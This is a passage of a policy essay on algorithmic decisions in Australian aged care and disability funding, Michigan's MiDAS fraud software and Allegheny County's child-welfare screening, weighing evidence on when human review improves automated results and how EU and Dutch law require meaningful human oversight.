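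The budget argument has force, but it supports limiting overrides better than banning them. The department could require written reasons, have a second clinician approve each increase, or set aside a small share of the funding for exceptions. Consistency is also worth less than it seems when the questionnaire misses something important, because two people with the same answers may then have very different needs.

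*Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged care system, accepts that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent but argues that it also serves to ration access and limit government spending. It adds that older people have few ways to assert their rights apart from a formal complaint, which is hard for anyone who is ill or frightened of institutions.

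Rationing can be legitimate, because a fixed budget has to be shared out somehow, but the department has told assessors that the algorithm allocates funding according to "clinical needs". If the government set the thresholds partly to fit the budget, a person's level reflects the budget as well as their needs, and an assessor who thinks the level is too low may be clinically correct. The decision to remove the override came just before a budget, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The government could settle the question by publishing how it chose the thresholds.

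### Escalation without the power to change the result

By mid-2026, the government had added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao reports that assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and asked how people could appeal.

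Frank, an invented example, is 84 and has dementia. He walks well and dresses himself, but he wanders out at night and has twice left the gas on. The algorithm puts him at level 3, which pays about $22,000 a year. His assessor is convinced he needs evening care, which he could get with the roughly $40,000 a year that level 5 pays.

Suppose first that the assessor forgot to record the gas. A senior colleague notices, the assessor adds it, and the algorithm moves Frank to level 5. Escalation works here because the mistake was in the facts recorded.

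Now suppose the assessor recorded everything correctly, but the rules give very little weight to danger at night when someone is physically fit. The colleague reads the file and agrees that level 3 is much too low, but there is nothing to correct, so the algorithm returns level 3 again. Although the colleague has more experience and authority than the assessor, neither can change the result. With an override, either of them could have put Frank at level 5 and written down why.

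In the second situation, assessors are also tempted to cheat. The assessor can help Frank only by falsely recording that he cannot dress himself. Some assessors would do this and others would refuse, so people with honest assessors would get less care. The false answers would also enter the data that the department uses to improve its algorithm, and that data would still contain nothing about danger at night. The officers who dealt with job seekers faced the same temptation.

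Escalation would be enough if the final reviewer could choose a different level. This might be better than letting every assessor override the result, because a small group of senior clinicians could treat similar exceptions alike and monitor the cost. The Ombudsman recommended something close to this: a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

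Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would go further in some respects. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result on clinical grounds, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got their case wrong. The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

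The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The new route could help people like Frank if the reviewer can set a different level or priority, but it will add little to the escalation pathway if the reviewer can only check the answers and rerun the algorithm. Limiting the route to "exceptional" circumstances could also exclude people who need it, because an algorithm that gives too little weight to a common problem such as dementia will make the same mistake in thousands of ordinary cases.

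### Disability budgets and the second run

Australia plans to use a similar method for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, most of them under 65. In 2021, the agency that runs the scheme shelved its earlier plan for standard assessments. Under the new plan, an assessor will complete a support needs assessment with each person, and computer-guided tools will then generate a budget. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that many people fear this will amount to "robo-planning".

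The assessment, called I-CAN, has a longer history than the aged care questionnaire. PWDA, a national organisation of people with disability, notes that the tool's developers have refined it over two decades and that other disability programmes already use it widely. PWDA welcomed its attention to people's surroundings and wellbeing as well as their medical condition, but said that the NDIS was complex and its participants diverse, so the agency would have to adapt, pilot and evaluate the tool with disabled people's help. Even if the assessment is well tested, the budget calculation may be unsound. When Taylor Fry reviewed the aged care data, for example, it approved the answers without examining the formula that turns them into money.

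Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to change the computer-generated budgets. It also reported that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can normally replace an official's decision with a better one, would lose the power to change a person's plan and could only send the case back for another assessment.

A second assessment can correct a poor first one, but not the formula. The first assessor may have been in a hurry, or the person may have been having an unusually good day. But suppose a woman with a spinal injury needs someone to turn her twice a night, the assessor records this accurately, and the formula allows too little money for night care. The tribunal hears her evidence, agrees with her and orders a new assessment. The second assessor records the same needs and the computer generates the same budget, so she could win her case every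 time without getting a night carer.

Repeating the assessment could even make a bad formula look reliable, because the agency could point to two separate assessments that produced the same figure. Their agreement would show only that both assessors had recorded her needs the same way, which nobody had disputed. To get her the right budget, somebody must be able to set a different amount for her or order the agency to change the formula. A new formula would also help everyone else with the same need, but she would go without enough night care until it was ready.

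## Whether caseworker judgement improves decisions

A nurse with the power to override the Arkansas algorithm could have restored Tammy Dobbs's care hours, but a nurse in a hurry could also have used that power to replace a correct result with a wrong one. Whether a human check reduces errors overall depends on how often the system is wrong and how well the person checking can tell its errors from its correct results.

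### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a system gets a share p of its cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, corrects a share d of the wrong results and mistakenly changes a share f of the correct ones. The check reduces the number of errors only if

p·d > (1 − p)·f

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds, both as a share of all cases. Say an agency decides 20,000 cases and 2 per cent of the results are wrong. The reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors and spoils 1 per cent of the correct results:

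- Errors before the check: 2% × 20,000 = 400
- Errors corrected: 30% × 400 = 120
- Correct results spoiled: 1% × 19,600 = 196
- Errors after the check: 400 − 120 + 196 = 476

Although this reviewer is 30 times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one, the check increases errors by 19 per cent because there are 49 correct results for every wrong one. The same reviewer would reduce errors if the system got more than about 3.2 per cent of cases wrong. An agency can therefore gain more by checking the cases where errors are most common. People who ask for a review probably have wrong results more often than people who don't. Reviewers of Australia's aged care tool changed 59 per cent of the results they ruled on.

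Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose the system raises a debt in all 20,000 cases, so that its 400 errors are false debts and the reviewer's 196 mistakes are cancellations of real ones. The government loses money in 196 cases, but 120 people no longer have to repay money they never owed. The check is worth having if a false debt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a cancelled real one, which most people would probably accept after Robodebt.

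The formula leaves out what an agency can learn from its reviewers. If they keep correcting the same mistake, the agency can fix the software, which lowers p for everyone. The formula also assumes that each case has a correct answer. Dana either attended her appointment or she didn't, but if the law allows both a warning and a week's penalty, neither choice is an error in the same sense. Error rates can therefore show whether caseworkers investigate facts well and, to some extent, whether they interpret rules well. They are much less useful for assessing discretion in the strict sense, where researchers can mostly measure only whether officials choose consistently.

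### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find fraud by people on unemployment benefit. The penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. Under state law, fraud requires an intentional false statement or omission. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the software determined intent. When records conflicted, it sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The software recorded fraud for anyone who answered the second question with "I needed the money", one of eight options, even if they had denied intending to deceive. It also recorded fraud for anyone who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

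One of Michigan's contractors had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. The system was therefore designed partly to bypass caseworkers' judgement.

The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings. The best-known result is that 93 per cent were wrong, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) both reported that December. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats the figure. But it covers only the first batch of computer-decided cases. The final results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were lower:

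| How the agency originally resolved the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred by the computer to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 85 and 44 per cent. The gap of 41 points is weaker evidence for human judgement than it would be if the agency had assigned cases to the two groups at random. A US Labor Department report quoted by the court found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it examined had been processed automatically because the person had not returned the questionnaire. The agency's reviewers later overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. Cases like these would have raised the computer's reversal rate, but they would also have raised the caseworkers' rate if caseworkers had decided them.

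Staff involvement also did not necessarily mean that staff used their own judgement. They could decide a case using the same if-then rules as the software, and the court found that the amount of human input varied from case to case. Official figures for the share of findings that were fully automated also differ. The final review implies 64 per cent, but the court records an agency estimate of about 15 per cent, presumably because the agency used a narrower definition.

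The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count for fraud findings that involved staff. The agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had spread the worker's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Robodebt produced false debts in the same way, and having staff involved did not prevent the error in Michigan either. In another 15 per cent, the agency reversed the finding after contacting the person and learning something new. An investigator could have tried to do that before making the finding.

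In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The software was worst at judging intention, which it had no real means of doing. But if 85 per cent of its findings were wrong, almost any check would have helped. Even cancelling half of them at random would have reduced the share of wrong decisions to 50 per cent. The Michigan case is therefore strong evidence that the software was bad, but much weaker evidence that the investigators had sound judgement.

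### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Better evidence about human checks comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a software fault created something close to an experiment. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 a statistical tool has scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county will remove the child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is very high, a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

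For a time, a glitch set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Workers could listen to the caller and look up the family's records, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* suggests that this access to the correct information helped them make better decisions.

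The finding is encouraging, but it does not show that the workers reduced errors overall. The reviewer in the worked example was also much more likely to change wrong results than correct ones, but still made the results worse overall. Most of the mistaken scores in Allegheny were close to the right ones. Scores were also counted as mistaken if they differed from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not they were wrong predictions about the child.

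*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the workers made the system fairer. It calculates that if the county had followed the tool in cases where workers had a choice, it would have investigated 67.9 per cent of the Black children reported and 50.0 per cent of the white children. Workers using the tool actually investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9.

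Before the county introduced the tool, however, the gap was 7.8 points. The workers seem to have kept the tool from widening the disparity, but they did little to narrow it. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that introducing the tool had no significant effect on disparities.

Stapleton and colleagues could not tell whether workers using the tool were more accurate than the tool alone. In their first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate by 4.5 points, but after the county supplied corrected data, the workers were more accurate by 2 points. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because the decision to investigate affects whether the county removes a child, which is one of the outcomes the tool is meant to predict.

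*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disparities in the investigation of low-risk children. The scores may have led workers to compare a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Although this seems to conflict with Stapleton and colleagues' result, they compared workers using a tool with the tool alone, while the experiment compared workers with and without a tool. Both results can hold, because people and algorithms can each correct some of the other's bias.

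### How much officials differ

Two people with the same case can get different decisions from different officials. The best-known evidence comes from American asylum courts. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared judges who worked in the same court and decided applications from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Courts assign these cases more or less at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a gap. At least one of the two judges must have decided a great many cases wrongly.

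Bail judges also do worse than statistical prediction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), trained an algorithm on past arrests in New York City and simulated letting it decide whom to release before trial. In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. These are estimates, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

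De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise studies of courts that gave judges risk scores. In these studies, jailing fell much less than reformers had hoped, or not at all, largely because some judges followed the recommendations far more than others. In one study, the gap between Black and white defendants grew, partly because judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants.

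Benefits offices have a similar problem, which *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) calls "benefits roulette". The researchers tested whether a language model could help eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When someone has quit a job, the official often has to send further questions to that person or the employer. The officials drafted questions for 200 old claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others. Senior staff then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

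On average, the model neither improved the questions nor saved significant time, but all eight officials called it useful. Only two of them benefited, and they said it often helped them find new topics to ask about. Reviewers strongly preferred other officials' drafts to these two officials' drafts when they worked without the model, but this preference disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that AI might make officials more consistent without taking the decision away from them. The model was a small one from 2024, because the claims data had to stay within the department's own systems. A current model would probably draft better questions.

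The same trial suggests that working conditions greatly affect the quality of judgement. The reviewers preferred the questions that officials wrote unaided during the trial to those the department had originally sent in the same cases, by 56 to 26 per cent. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because researchers were watching, but they also had no backlog to clear. If the lack of a backlog explains the difference, some of the apparently poor judgement in benefits offices is due to the overload Lipsky described, and more time per case would improve decisions whether or not the agency bought software.

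### Caseworkers and language models together

The most direct recent test of caseworkers checking an AI's answers comes from Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. A control group answered without help, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers wrote these suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

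Unaided caseworkers got 49 per cent of the questions right. With the best chatbots, which were at least 96 per cent accurate, they got 76 per cent right. That is a large improvement, but caseworkers still gave many wrong answers when the chatbot had given the right one. With chatbots that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate, they got 73 per cent right, so an agency would have got better answers from even these chatbots alone.

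The study gives real values for d and f on 35 questions, most of them hard. Caseworkers found the right answer 18.5 per cent of the time after a wrong suggestion, and gave a wrong answer about 27 per cent of the time after a correct one. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong in more than about 59 per cent of cases.

The caseworkers' main difficulty was that they could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. The accuracy they perceived barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 to about 30 per cent, a clear case of automation bias.

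These caseworkers were at a disadvantage, though. They advise people on a dozen or more programmes but do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The clients in the questions were imaginary, so the caseworkers could not phone them. The experiment therefore tested whether people can check an AI's interpretation of complicated rules from memory, which they mostly can't. It did not test whether caseworkers can improve decisions by investigating and finding information the AI lacks. In Allegheny, by contrast, screeners could use information from the caller and the family's records.

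Experiments in many other fields show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

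In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update covering only generative AI, which includes language models. It reports results from 420 papers that AI agents found and analysed. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular benefits office.

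For an agency giving its caseworkers a new AI tool, the relevant comparison is between people using the tool and people working alone, and it favours the tool. An agency deciding whether to keep a person in an automated process should compare the person and the AI together with the AI alone. As AI improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct results that the reviewer could wrongly change.

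People and AI working together did better in experiments that gave them different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. It makes sense for benefits offices, though, because a caseworker who phones the claimant adds information, while one who rereads the file after the AI may add only another opinion.

An agency that divides work according to what AI cannot do will need to keep testing what AI can do. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (January 2026), a study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's case notes but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. It concluded that this task takes a social worker's judgement. The models it tested are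 old by now, and newer ones may be able to do the task. Caseworkers may also stop using a tool for their own reasons. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot in Los Angeles.

### What a person is owed whatever the average

Some people would want a caseworker to consider Dana's case even if software made fewer mistakes. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the underlying idea individual justice. It requires assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones, and Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully do this. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms rely on facts about populations, while the law is committed to evaluating each individual carefully. On this view, a formula based on thousands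 of missed appointments would wrong Dana even if it usually gave the right answer, because nobody would have considered her case.

The main objection is that people generalise too. A caseworker believes Dana's story about the bus partly because buses do break down and most people who say so are telling the truth. An official who refused to generalise could not evaluate evidence. If the caseworker and the software both rely on patterns in past cases, it is hard to see why Dana should prefer the one that applies them less accurately. Individual attention can also harm other people. In the worked example, 76 more people got a wrong decision when a reviewer considered all 20,000 cases individually.

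Defenders of individual justice can accept that everyone generalises and still argue that a caseworker can respond to facts that a formula leaves out. Suppose Dana missed the appointment because she was giving evidence in court. A caseworker who distrusts most excuses can make an exception on hearing this, but a formula with no place for it will return the same result whatever she says. On this version of the argument, Dana is owed a hearing from someone who can understand an unexpected fact and change the decision because of it. Lord Reid required much the same of the ministry in *British Oxygen*.

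This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up part of Binns's claim. If what matters is the ability to respond to new facts, a machine with this ability would meet the requirement, unless there is some further reason why the listener must be human. Many human decisions also fail to meet this standard. The officers who cancelled Australian job seekers' payments listened to people's excuses, but their software gave them no way to act on anything else they heard.

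Errors added by caseworker judgement still have a cost, but an agency can decide who bears it. If caseworkers hear everyone who faces an adverse decision and can change the result only in that person's favour, no claimant ends up worse off for having been heard, and the government pays for the mistakes. This works for debts and penalties, but less well for home care, which has to come from a fixed budget.

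Individual justice is also a better argument for giving some tasks to caseworkers than others. If Dana was at the office and the receptionist forgot to check her in, she mainly needs the agency to get the facts right and has little reason to care whether a person or a machine does it. But if the law lets the agency choose between a warning and a week without money, the agency cannot settle the choice by being more accurate, and she has a much stronger claim to have someone consider her circumstances.

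## When human oversight is only nominal

Oversight is nominal when a person formally takes part in a decision but has no realistic way to change the result. For example, the assessment delegates who approve the results of Australia's aged care algorithm cannot change them, so older people would get the same funding without the delegates' review. Nominal oversight is hard to recognise from outside because a powerless reviewer of a bad system approves nearly everything, as does a careful reviewer of a good one.

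### Four conditions and how to test them

Human involvement is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. All four are necessary. An auditor can test for each one without asking the agency's staff to assess their own performance.

Reviewers need information about the case, an explanation of how the system reached its result, and a way to find out more. An auditor could check this by looking at decisions that a tribunal later overturned and asking whether the reviewer who approved them could have seen the evidence of the error on screen or obtained it with a phone call. Officers in the manual version of Robodebt could see the total earnings an employer had reported, but their procedure let them raise a debt without finding out when the person had earned the money.

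The auditor could test whether reviewers have enough time by asking experienced officers to redo a sample of cases with no deadline, then comparing their times with those in the system's log. If a careful review takes 20 minutes and the typical case was open for 90 seconds, the reviews are nominal regardless of the written procedure.

Competence is the ability to distinguish the system's errors from its correct results, and a training certificate is weak evidence of it. The best test is to plant cases with known errors in the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers catch and how many correct results they spoil, since these two rates determine whether a check reduces errors at all. (The agency has to pull the planted cases before any letters go out.)

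Authority is the easiest condition to test. The auditor asks a reviewer to change a result in a copy of the system and checks whether the claimant's letter would change too. The officers who dealt with Australian job seekers would have failed this test, although they had spoken to each person and knew why they had missed an appointment. Some reviewers have formal authority but are discouraged from using it. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a page of reasons, or if the team has a savings target like the Dutch benefits department's, reviewers will agree more often than they should. The auditor should therefore also compare the work each choice requires and find out what happened to staff who often overrode the system.

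The override rate alone does not show whether reviewers are checking results carefully. If they change 1 per cent of results, the system may be right 99 per cent of the time, or the reviewers may be approving results without paying attention. Finding out which is true requires planting errors and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

### What 20,000 reviews a week would take

Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week. If a person had spent five minutes on each case, the reviews would have taken about 1,670 hours a week. That is the work of 44 full-time staff on a 38-hour week, not counting leave, training or breaks.

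| Time per case | Hours a week | Full-time staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 333 | 9 |
| 5 minutes | 1,667 | 44 |
| 30 minutes | 10,000 | 263 |
| 2 hours | 40,000 | 1,053 |

At an assumed $150,000 each, forty-four reviewers would have cost $6.6 million a year, only about 2 per cent of the average annual savings the government expected from the budget package containing the scheme. But they would have achieved very little. A reviewer with five minutes for Mia's file would have seen that her employer reported $26,000 for the whole year and that the software had divided it by 26 correctly. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask her employer when she left, and possibly wait days for an answer.

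If a proper enquiry takes two hours, the same caseload needs more than 1,000 staff and costs about $158 million a year, nearly half of the expected savings. An agency that promises human review of every case at this volume will be under strong pressure to limit each review to five minutes. The number of reviewers is a better guide to how thorough the reviews will be than the wording of the promise.

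### Deferring to the system, and deferring selectively

Even reviewers who have enough time may accept a wrong result. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Another is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, which suggests that they were not deferring to machines in particular.

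The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants who did a similar task shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways or have guessed what the experiment was about.

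These results offer only limited reassurance about automation bias. Participants did not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but the result would be the same if they deferred too much to both. They also had the contradictory evidence in front of them and no backlog of cases.

Experiments with language models have mostly compared people who get advice with people who get none, and in these comparisons wrong advice has a large effect. In the Los Angeles experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help, so the errors did not come simply from a lack of knowledge. An agency also can't rely on surveys of its reviewers to establish that they are using an AI system well, since most of the Colorado officials who called their language model useful wrote no better questions with it.

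Through selective adherence, reviewers can make a fair system unfair. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people with Dutch names and 100 with Moroccan names, and reviewers clear 40 of the first group but only 20 of the second. That leaves 60 people with Dutch names and 80 with Moroccan names wrongly flagged. The reviewers have corrected 30 per cent of the errors, which looks like healthy oversight, but they have also introduced a disparity that the model did not have. Auditors who plant errors to test reviewers should therefore plant the same errors under different names.

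### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that such policies do harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
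3. So requiring oversight does not fix a faulty algorithm or protect people from it.
4. But the requirement reassures the public, and lets agencies and vendors answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge.
5. Governments therefore adopt faulty algorithms that they would otherwise have had to justify or abandon.

Most oversight policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee these systems effectively. The claim that they can't is too broad, however. It fits reviewers who reread the same file as the system better than it fits Allegheny County's call screeners or the officials who phoned Australian job seekers, because the screeners and officials had information that the system lacked. Green also accepts that some changes can improve oversight, so the disagreement is partly about how often agencies will pay for them, and the staffing calculation supports Green on that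 point.

There is good evidence that human oversight reassures people. The minister who defended the aged care tool relied partly on the delegates' approval. It is much harder to show that governments would have abandoned their algorithms if they couldn't point to human oversight. Robodebt's designers promoted the scheme as having as little human involvement as possible, and the government went ahead anyway. Dropping the oversight requirement might leave people subject to the same algorithm, with no person to contact.

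Green doesn't propose dropping human oversight, though. Under what Green calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would have to approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could start. This sensibly shifts the burden of proof to the agency. But institutional oversight can be nominal too, as it was when Cabinet considered the misleading proposal for Robodebt.

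### Blame for the person nearest the machine

Nominal oversight also affects who takes the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system acts as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure even if they had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it.

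One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Early accounts blamed operator error, but the panel's designers had given the operators no direct indication of whether the valve was closed.

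The Australian health department did something similar when it blamed its assessors for wrong funding levels. Elish's account would be a poor excuse for an assessor who had recorded a visit carelessly, but a fair rule based on the four conditions is that officials are responsible for failing to correct an error only if they could have found it and changed the result. Otherwise, whoever designed the job is responsible.

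Schmitz and Bryson describe a related failure, in which nobody takes the blame. They call an arrangement that allows this an "ethics sink", and argue that it results from choices about the technology and the institution, not inevitably from using AI. They want agencies to keep clear lines of human accountability and to ensure that staff can check whether a system is working correctly. This partially answers Green, because it implies that better design can make oversight real. It also suggests that an agency is negligent if it gives staff responsibility without any means of checking the system. Robodebt suggests that senior officials can be held responsible, since its most serious findings concerned them, but this took a royal commission.

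### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has addressed this problem since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces an earlier British version of the text with the same main exceptions.

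Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency could try to avoid it by having somebody click "approve". Under European regulators' guidelines, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes guidance from July 2025 that goes further, requiring assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received. By that standard, a reviewer who only checks the software's arithmetic on Mia's file is not meaningfully involved.

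In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, and it declined to give details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as when a low score leads to refusal in almost every case. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

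The judgment alarmed Dutch public bodies, which use scores to choose whom to check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that they could continue without special legislation if a person then meaningfully assessed each selected case and if they checked for discrimination before and during use. A member of parliament asked whether this was laxer than the court's reading, and the Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) replied in writing. The advice seems compatible with the judgment as long as the person's assessment is real. But whether a decision "draws strongly" on the score is an awkward test of that, since a careful official will also follow a very accurate score nearly every time.

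Governments can take the simpler step of passing a law that authorises full automation. Germany's section 35a does this for decisions that involve no discretion. Article 22 then requires safeguards for the person's interests, but it does not require an official to consider each case before the decision takes effect.

Enforcement has been slow even where regulators found no human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions to block drivers' accounts, including for suspected fraud and low customer ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million* (the figure is in dollars) reports Uber's reply that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals.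 If a regulator needs six years to establish that no one reviewed a decision, a driver or claimant has little hope of proving that a reviewer had only 90 seconds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

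These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation delaying them came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The rules for benefit systems and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 14 may have some influence before then, because Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' 2025 consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* already used it to help interpret the GDPR.

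Article 14 covers information, competence and authority better than the GDPR does, and it is the only one of these laws to mention automation bias. But it only requires that a person be able to intervene, even if nobody does in most cases, and it sets no minimum time for a review. An agency could therefore buy a system with a good override function but employ only nine people to oversee 20,000 decisions a week.

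The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which does not count as AI. That excludes Robodebt's averaging and probably the Australian aged care tool, which its department insists is not AI. The Act would cover an AI agent doing the same work, so it will regulate the new technology more strictly than the kind that produced most of the disasters.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

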